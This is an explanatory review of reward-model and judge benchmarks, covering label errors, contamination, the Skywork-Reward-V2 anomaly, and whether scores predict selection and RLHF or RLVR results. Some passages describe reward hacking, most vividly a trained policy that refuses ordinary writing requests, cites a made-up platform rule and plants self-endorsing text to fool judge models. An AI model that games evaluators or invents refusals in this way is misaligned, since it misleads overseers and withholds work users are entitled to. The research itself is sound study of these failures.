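The flag counts are only a rough guide to how many labels are wrong, because about a fifth of all flags are false alarms and the test misses many errors. RM-Bench's 596 flags also come from far fewer prompts, because each prompt appears in up to nine pairs.

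The share of comparisons flagged varies more within RM-Bench than between benchmarks. The test flagged 32% of the hard chat comparisons but only 2% of the mathematics comparisons. A low score on hard comparisons is therefore much better evidence of style bias in mathematics than in chat.

RewardBench 2, which Land helped to build, has the highest rate despite its newer prompts. Its worst domain is precise instruction following, where the test flagged 21% of items even though a program checked whether responses followed the instructions. One item required the word "aside" in the response's fifteenth sentence. A losing response meets this requirement, but the official winner puts the word in the wrong place.

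JudgeBench's flagged items are mostly ambiguous. In the eight that Land and Bikel describe in detail, both responses are right, both are wrong, or the question has no settled answer. A judge that guessed on all 21 flagged items and was right on the rest would score about 95.6%. The best judges of 2026 already score about 96% when they see each pair once, so JudgeBench may not be able to measure much more improvement. This estimate is rough, partly because the audit began with 249 JudgeBench pairs rather than the original 350.

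### The Skywork-Reward-V2 anomaly

Mislabelled items can also show whether a model has learned a benchmark's labels, because a judge that works out the answers should often disagree with incorrect labels. On the four benchmarks for judges and reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the detected mislabels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It didn't stand out on the multiple-choice tests.

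Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. The model may have trained on benchmark items by accident, or its developers may have over-optimised for the benchmarks when they generated data and selected models. The researchers couldn't check the training data for benchmark items because Skywork has not released it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that they gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained the main models on 26 million of them. These models' RM-Bench scores rise unevenly with size. The Llama versions scored 76.3% with 1 billion parameters, 81.1% with 3 billion and 92.8% with 8 billion. The Qwen3 versions, trained on the same pairs, scored 81.6% with 4 billion and 82.6% with 8 billion. The jump in the largest Llama version might come from memorisation or from a real advantage of that starting model.

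A test from outside Skywork points to a different version of the model. In JudgeBench's knowledge section, responses end with the chosen letter repeated five times, as the prompt requires. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, removed that instruction and the repeated letters, neither of which affects whether an answer is right. After this change, the accuracy of an experimental variant with "40M" in its name, trained on additional pairs, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, a net loss of 21 of the 154 test pairs. Four other Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points.

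Zhilin Wang interprets the larger drop as a sign of overfitting to JudgeBench's format. But the audited model appears to be the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama version, which had the smallest drop of the five. The format test therefore doesn't confirm the audit's finding, though the ordinary version could still have learned labels from other benchmarks.

Real skill could also explain part of the 78%. RM-Bench supplies about three quarters of the most strongly flagged items in the four benchmarks. A reward model that reliably prefers a short accurate answer to a detailed one with a planted error would agree with many of RM-Bench's disputed labels. Such skill is less likely to explain agreement with official answers that contain plain factual mistakes.

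The anomaly is large enough to affect a leaderboard. In Malik and colleagues' results, the model leads RewardBench 2 with 84.1%, two points ahead of the next evaluator. The most strongly flagged items make up 4.6% of the RewardBench 2 items tested. If the 40-point difference in agreement held on those items, it would add just under two points to the model's score, about as much as its lead.

### Contamination through reused prompts

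A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions can score too high even if every label is correct. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident when benchmarks and training sets draw on the same older datasets. Lambert and colleagues warned in the RewardBench paper that some models might have trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two of the benchmark's sources.

In 2024 the RewardBench team told Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in the training data for its first reward models might overlap with the benchmark. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then searched several training sets for runs of words that also appeared in RewardBench prompts (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024).

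| Training set | Overlapping training prompts | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

Most of Skywork's overlap was in synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the prompts and then reproduced them. If so, a developer could contaminate a training set without copying from the benchmark.

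With the overlap removed, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, up from 92.5%, and its 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3%, up from 93.8%. A matching prompt doesn't contain the benchmark's two responses or show which one is labeled better, so it may give a reward model little help. Preference 700K was part of the early data for Skywork-Reward-V2, but for the same reason, shared prompts alone would not explain why that model's preferences match wrong labels.

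Training on complete benchmark items can have a much larger effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers added three copies of six problem-solving benchmarks to a model's training data. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained only on clean data. None of these studies includes a comparable experiment on a judge benchmark.

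Searching for matching words catches only some contamination. Zhilin Wang points out that the search can miss paraphrased questions and multiple-choice questions with shuffled options. New prompts, which make up most of RewardBench 2, offer better protection, but only until the benchmark is public and developers can train on it. Wang therefore recommends keeping some benchmarks private.

A wrong answer key can also help expose contamination. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of 47 contract-checking cases, one of which accidentally required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. A system that handled the full stop correctly would fail that case, so a perfect score became a warning sign. Known mislabels could serve the same purpose in a judge benchmark if the maintainers kept them secret. Land and Bikel have published the ones they found so that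 maintainers can correct them, but publication also lets developers train future models to avoid them.

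## Whether reward model scores predict selection and training results

Even if all its labels are correct, a benchmark helps a developer only if its scores predict how well reward models work in use. A reward model with a higher score should pick better responses in best-of-N selection and train a better policy in RLHF. Benchmark scores predict selection results fairly well, but they predict training results poorly once a reward model is reasonably accurate.

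Most of the evidence is reported as correlations. A Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. A Spearman correlation uses the same scale to measure how closely two rankings agree.

### Ten reward models with known flaws

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested both predictions in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the researchers optimised one policy with the proxy and another with the true reward, then computed

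$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where *J* is the average true reward and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the starting policy. A value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the true reward, and 0 means that it brought no improvement.

The proxies' accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO. The paper calls the link weak, which seems too harsh for 0.75. Its more important finding is that proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The setting probably overstates how well accuracy predicts results, because these ten models differ only in how many of their training labels were wrong, while real reward models differ in many other ways.

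A reward model's accuracy on a particular subject predicted selection results on that subject, but not always training results. Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs had a Spearman correlation with results on mathematics prompts of 0.61 for best-of-N selection but only 0.15 for PPO training. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training, which uses all of them to change the same policy.

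The most informative pairs for predicting selection results compared a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a good response with a middling one. This is probably because training pushes the policy further, so the reward model ends up comparing mostly good responses. The PPO result favours benchmarks with errors that are hard to see. Using five responses per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly, raising the Spearman correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for selection and to 0.67 for PPO.

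### Policies judged by people

For Preference Proxy Evaluations, Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models by using each to train a policy. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the researchers paired a reward model's highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

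Five of the nine policies scored 11 to 38 points above the original Llama model on the Arena's rating scale. The other four scored 2 to 6 points below it, within the margin of error of about 10 points. People saw no improvement in one of those four even though it was trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked correct answers on JudgeBench better than any other reward model in Tan and colleagues' study.

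Accuracy on the benchmark's own human votes was the best single predictor of the Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Using a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to as much as 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

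Correctness was a somewhat weaker predictor. In the published scores, average accuracy on the five correctness tests correlates with the Arena results at about 0.60, and accuracy on mathematics alone correlates at about 0.75.

These numbers are imprecise. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category, so the best result is probably partly due to chance.

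The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Past human votes ought to predict new ones, including voters' preference for longer answers. Adjusting the Arena scores for style slightly lowered the correlations for human preference but didn't change those for correctness. A developer who cares mainly about right answers should therefore rely more on the correctness results than on the headline figure.

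Using DPO also makes this a less demanding test. Each reward model scored the original Llama's responses once, before training began, so training never rewarded the policy for new responses that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO, which scores new responses throughout training, may need different qualities in a reward model.

### RM-Bench and its four reward models

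The RM-Bench paper states in its abstract that the benchmark "strongly correlates" with policy performance. The evidence is a correlation of 0.55 with a p-value of 0.07, meaning a correlation at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time if there were no relationship. For the original RewardBench, the paper reports a correlation of 0.21 with a p-value of 0.51.

Liu and colleagues based both figures on only four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series and the policies that PPO had trained with them. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, so each reward model apparently counts three times, once each for mathematics, code and safety. Three results from one model aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger than the p-values imply. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code responses tend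 to share one style. Choosing a measure for each task makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance.

In the body of the paper, Liu and colleagues more accurately call the correlation moderate and "trending toward significance". There is too little data to show that RM-Bench predicts training results better than RewardBench does.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 selection

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test of selection. They used a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven established tests covering mathematics, programming, factual recall, general reasoning, instruction following and open-ended chat. For each of 113 reward models, they selected the response it scored highest on every prompt, then graded those selections as if they were the policy's only answers.

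Average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with average results on the seven tests. A straight line through the data would account for about three quarters of the variation in those results between reward models (0.87² ≈ 0.76). Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality was the best predictor overall, while math was especially good at predicting results in mathematics and programming.

This result depends partly on the choice of policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of their 16 responses were correct. If all 16 are correct, any choice is correct, so the test can't separate good reward models from bad ones. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to a policy that is often wrong. For a strong policy, selection matters mainly on its hardest questions, where its wrong answers are also harder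 to recognise.

The wide range in the reward models' quality also makes a high correlation easier to get. Among nine decent reward models with individual results in the paper, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is about 0.7, and much of that depends on the weakest model.

### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of their reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO. They chose models that differed in starting point, training data and benchmark score, including three that were made deliberately poor by training on reversed preferences. The table shows six of the 17. The best-of-16 column gives the average on the seven tests, and the PPO column gives the trained policy's average on nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before training.

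| Starting point of the reward model | Training data | RewardBench 2 (%) | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

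Nine of the reward models came from the same family as the policy and had training prompts that matched those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%, but the policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one. Within this range, higher benchmark scores did not visibly improve the policies, although the three poor reward models did produce worse ones.

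PPO results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy didn't match. The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and gave the best best-of-16 results, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy's starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Policies scored 57.0 and 58.5 when trained with two reward models that started from Tulu but learned only from Skywork's data, whose prompts didn't match those used in PPO.

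The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results depends heavily on which reward models are included. It is about 0.7 across all 17 runs, but without the worst reward model it falls to about 0.2. Among the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8%, it is about −0.7, because those with the highest scores happened to be mismatched. A developer choosing between good reward models would be comparing models like these 14.

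Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.96 with RM-Bench scores and 0.97 with RewardBench scores. Malik and colleagues found the same mismatch problem with every benchmark they checked, so switching to another one wouldn't have helped. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy family, instead of downloading the finished model.

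The experiment covers one policy, and only five of its reward models were mismatched. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so a policy that improved and then deteriorated would still look good. They don't establish why a mismatch does so much harm, though they found that the gap remained when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

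### A comparison from personalised answers

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models prefer the response that suits a particular user's stated needs when people have rated both responses highly for accuracy and helpfulness. Ma, Gao and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy on this benchmark and compared the ranking with results from best-of-16 selection and PPO. The policy was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model judged its answers.

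The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier collections of personalised preferences. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is a faithful predictor, but with six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. They point out that each accuracy score is based on about a thousand pairs. That makes the scores more precise but doesn't add models to the ranking.

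Their strongest-looking figures, 0.92 and 0.93, use a different measure, NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking. A useless ranking does not score zero on NDCG. The two earlier collections scored between 0.66 and 0.70 despite having almost no rank correlation with the results.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of the gaps between them affects how fast a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure those gaps by the reward variance over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

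$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)\right)^2\right]$$

where *r̄*(*x*) is the average score of those responses. The variance is low if the reward model gives similar scores to everything the policy is likely to write.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose that a policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, an update changes the parameter of response *y* by

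$$\eta \, \pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar{r}\right)$$

where *η* is the step size, here 1. The table compares two reward models.

| | Policy's probability | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the correct response | 20% | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Score of the partly correct response | 50% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Score of the wrong response | 30% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
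| Reward variance | | 0.00005 | 0.095 |
| Probability of the correct response after one update | | 20.05% | 23.2% |

The accurate reward model puts all three responses in the right order but barely changes the policy. The other model gets the order of the two inferior responses wrong but raises the probability of the correct one about 70 times as much. In best-of-N selection, only the order matters, so the accurate model would be at least as good. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for selection.

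For training, they prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

where Var is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, this minimum time rises by a factor of ten. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while one that gets nearly every pair wrong can be fast. The fast model needs only to give one good response a much higher score than everything else.

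Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold without making the model any better, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Some training algorithms rescale the scores further. GRPO, for example, divides by the spread of scores within each group of responses, which would remove most of the difference in the example above. The theorems therefore apply most directly to algorithms without this step.

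In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They compared five trained reward models with an artificial one, made by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The artificial model was perfectly accurate, but the policy trained with it improved more slowly than those trained with the less accurate models. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

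The negative figure comes from only six reward models, and the artificial one was both the most accurate and the slowest, so the figure doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the less accurate models even outperformed training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, so accuracy matters more the longer training continues.

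The best reward model also depends on the policy, because scores that separate one policy's likely responses may not separate another's. Razin and colleagues tested several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4% to 90.9%, and found that different reward models were best for different policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest score variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in the scores it gave. However, it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

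### Errors that help and errors that hurt

Pairwise accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of a mistake depends on the policy. A wrong score for a response the policy almost never gives has little effect, because policy gradient training weights each response by its probability. Underrating a response that is already below average also usually does little harm.

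Some reward model errors speed up learning. If a policy gives a mediocre answer more often than the best one, scoring the mediocre answer accurately can make the policy favor it for a long time. The less accurate reward model in the table above avoids this by underrating the partly correct response. If it had given that response an accurate score of 0.5, the probability of the correct response would have risen to 21.8% instead of 23.2%. The error is useful only if the goal is a fully correct answer and a partly correct one has little value.

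Shang and colleagues used these ideas to weight ranking mistakes by how much they should affect training. The weighted scores usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did across policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, but the correlations were sometimes weak. Computing a weighted score requires knowing how likely the policy is to give each response, so a benchmark can't publish one score that holds for every policy.

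### How optimisation finds a reward model's mistakes

Benchmark responses come from other models, but during policy training a reward model scores the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on other models' responses and another only on the policy's. The first was right on 76% of pairs from other models but only 59% of pairs from the policy, while the second was right on 63% and 66%, respectively. A benchmark made of other models' responses would rank the first well ahead, although it was worse for training the policy.

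Wen, Lou and colleagues, by contrast, found that testing on responses from the policy's own model didn't consistently improve the predictions. The difference probably comes from how each group made its reward models. Training on reversed labels makes a reward model worse on responses from every source, so testing on any set of responses reveals the damage. Training on responses from one source makes a reward model better on that source than on others, so testing it on the wrong source gives misleading results.

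Selection and training also don't sample responses evenly, because both favour the ones with the highest scores. Those include good responses and also responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Wen, Lou and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If selection raises the score by one point, the true reward then rises on average by

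$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where *σ<sub>r</sub>*² is the variance of the true reward and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. They relate *d* to pairwise accuracy, *a*, through an integral that they solve numerically, but it simplifies to

$$d = \sin^2\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

When a reward model picks the better answer 90% of the time, about 90% of a gain in its score reflects a real improvement in the answers. That share falls to half at 75% accuracy and to about a tenth at 60%.

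In this simple case, the true reward keeps rising, though more slowly than the score. In the experiments, selecting from more responses rarely lowered the true reward under one choice of true reward, but under another it eventually did so for nearly every proxy, even though the proxies had similar accuracy. The scores must have contained errors that weren't random noise, and accuracy alone didn't reveal them.

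A rare flaw in a reward model can have little effect on benchmark accuracy or best-of-16 selection but a large effect on PPO training. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that makes the reward model give it the top score. A benchmark of ordinary responses would almost never include such a response, so the flaw would hardly affect accuracy. In best-of-16 selection, about 1.6% of groups would contain the trick, and a response with the trick would be selected each time. PPO would give the trick a high reward whenever it appeared, making it more likely to appear again, until the policy used it constantly.

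The most familiar way for a policy to exploit a reward model is to write longer answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes and found that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter model raised its reward mainly this way. With a 72-billion-parameter model, answer lengths stayed much more stable and the policy scored about 3% higher on a set of competition mathematics problems. Higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily lead to better results on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, and whether the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more.

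### Training policies with reasoning judges

Reasoning judges score much higher on benchmarks than judges that answer immediately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning judges also train better policies, using general prompts that mostly have no checkable answer. They treated a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its ratings of responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They then used each small judge to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b rate the policies' responses.

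Agreement with the gold standard, measured by a statistic where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, did not predict what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold-standard rating of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Never became high |
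| 4B, reasoning, distilled from the gold standard first | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled from the gold standard first | 89.3 | Became very high |

Training failed with the judge that had the highest agreement but succeeded with one that scored almost four points lower. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet training succeeded with one and failed with the other. In the failed runs, the policies still earned nearly the maximum score from the judge used to train them. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the collapse.

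Agreement was informative in some cases. When the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges at low, medium and high effort, agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and the policies' gold-standard ratings generally improved too.

The very high ratings were another failure. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them followed the same pattern. For example, the response to a request for an essay on habits that lead to success began with a refusal on the grounds that platform rules forbade such essays. The refusal preceded text that marked the end of the response, endorsed the refusal as correct, and cited a made-up rule to support it. gpt-oss-120b gave such responses high ratings, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

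The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy, a small model that was refusing to write, ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. A second policy used different tricks and did even better. It was trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs and had agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of pairs.

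The experiment therefore shows that reasoning judges trained policies to score higher under the gold standard, but it gives no evidence that those policies were more useful. It also shows that the gold standard had a weakness that its ratings of ordinary responses didn't reveal. Many of the correlations in this field use a language model or another reward model as the measure of success, so they could have the same problem. Human votes and tests with answer keys are harder to exploit in this way.

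A judge's reasoning may contain useful information that its verdicts lack. *R-Align* (2026) reports that judges' plain accuracy on three benchmarks correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with RLHF results. On one of them, HelpSteer3, a stricter score that also checks whether the judge gave sound reasons had a correlation of 0.95. However, the judges' plain accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, which would make any correlation with accuracy look weak. A judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason may still be easier for a policy to exploit, because a new response can satisfy the bad reason without being better.

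## How verifier errors affect reinforcement learning

A verifier's benchmark accuracy only roughly predicts how training with it will affect a policy. Very inaccurate verifiers tend to make the policy worse and very accurate ones tend to improve it, but verifiers with similar accuracy can have quite different effects. As with learned reward models, the effect depends a lot on whether the policy can learn to produce the responses that the verifier misjudges.

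### VerifyBench's training experiments

Yan and colleagues tested their benchmark by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath-103K, a set of math problems with reference answers. They repeated the training with each of five verifiers, math-verify and four prompted judges, and tracked the policy's accuracy on three other sets of math problems.

In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, the policy improved clearly when the judge was gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B, which score 94.8% and 92.0% on VerifyBench. They report that training with the weaker judges, Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Llama 3.2 3B (61.0%), left the policy worse than it was before.

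Yan and colleagues also used verifiers to filter training examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated 64 solutions to each question in two training sets, and they trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the ones a verifier accepted. Filtering with gpt-oss-20b gave better results on three tests than filtering with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scores 73.1% on VerifyBench.

A low VerifyBench score is therefore a good reason to avoid a verifier, but the experiments include too few verifiers to show that one with 95% accuracy will train a better policy than one with 92%. Other results suggest that a more accurate verifier often improves the policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify classifies responses far more accurately than math-verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier added 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter.

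### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Most RLVR training uses GRPO, which was also used to train several of the reasoning judges. In RLVR, a response's reward is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. Its advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose that the verifier's errors are random, so that it accepts any incorrect response with probability FPR and rejects any correct one with probability FNR. The average reward is then 1 − FNR for correct responses and FPR for incorrect ones. Subtracting the group average lowers both by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them unchanged:

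$$J = (1 - \text{FNR}) - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. If a share *π* of the responses is correct, the verifier accepts a share *q* = FPR + *πJ* of all responses, and the standard deviation of the rewards is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). In a large group, the average advantage of correct responses over incorrect ones is therefore

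$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict how a policy changes during training. In the simplest version of their model, the policy has one correct and one incorrect way to answer, and the share of correct responses changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,\pi^2(1-\pi)^2$$

where *η* is the step size. Only *J* can be negative, so its sign determines whether the policy gets better or worse. If *π* is zero, the rate is zero too, because a policy that never answers correctly gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce.

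Accuracy can hide a *J* of zero. The table compares four verifiers on a policy that is right 10% of the time.

| Verifier | FPR (%) | FNR (%) | Accuracy (%) | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 100 | 90.0 | 0 |
| Mostly misses correct responses | 5 | 50 | 90.5 | 0.45 |
| Mostly accepts wrong responses | 50 | 5 | 54.5 | 0.45 |
| Makes both errors equally often | 20 | 20 | 80.0 | 0.60 |

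The verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but it gives every response in a group the same reward, so the policy learns nothing. The verifier with 80% accuracy has the highest *J* of the four.

Half of the responses in VerifyBench are correct, so a judge's accuracy on it equals (1 + *J*)/2. The scores therefore imply a *J* of 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.22 for Llama 3.2 3B. If their errors were random, both judges should have improved the policy, though more slowly than the better judges did. Either *J* was much lower on that policy's responses than on VerifyBench, or the errors weren't random.

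### Experiments with flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table shows the averages over five runs for each setting after 1,410 steps.

| FPR (%) | FNR (%) | *J* | Problems solved (%) |
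|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The policy improved when *J* was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was slightly negative. In the theory, a positive *J* below 1 only slows learning, and the policy eventually becomes as good as one trained without errors. The experiment was too short to check this. Even if the theory is right, a developer with a fixed budget would end up with a worse policy. Many training setups penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, which makes it settle at a level that depends on *J*. Longer training then wouldn't make it as good as a policy trained without errors.

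At a *J* of 0.3, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives. One possible reason is that false positives add variation to the rewards, and GRPO divides by that variation. By the formula, when 10% of responses are correct and *J* is 0.45, as in two rows of the earlier table, the advantage gap is 1.53 if most errors are false negatives and 0.90 if most are false positives.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports less consistent results from a similar experiment. The highest reward during training was 0.896 with a false negative rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. When the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the order reversed: the highest reward was 0.860 when the false negative rate was higher and 0.886 when the false positive rate was higher. Nearly all settings had only one run. The paper concludes that the differences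 don't show that either kind of error is generally preferable, partly because swapping the rates also changes the verifier's accuracy.

The best-known evidence that training tolerates errors comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They reversed every reward on a randomly chosen share of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the mathematics test MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. At 50%, where *J* is zero, the model learned nothing. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

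The choice of test may also partly explain the Qwen result. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 models do not transfer to Llama or OLMo. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help, but a rising score on MATH-500 is weak evidence that the rewards were informative.

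Wrong reference answers differ from random flips because they reward the same mistake every time. Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes the idea that RLVR is robust to them, as well as a result in which "100% incorrect" answers lowered performance by only 5%. Gupta and Joshi describe how Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with a model's own supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% of these were right. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

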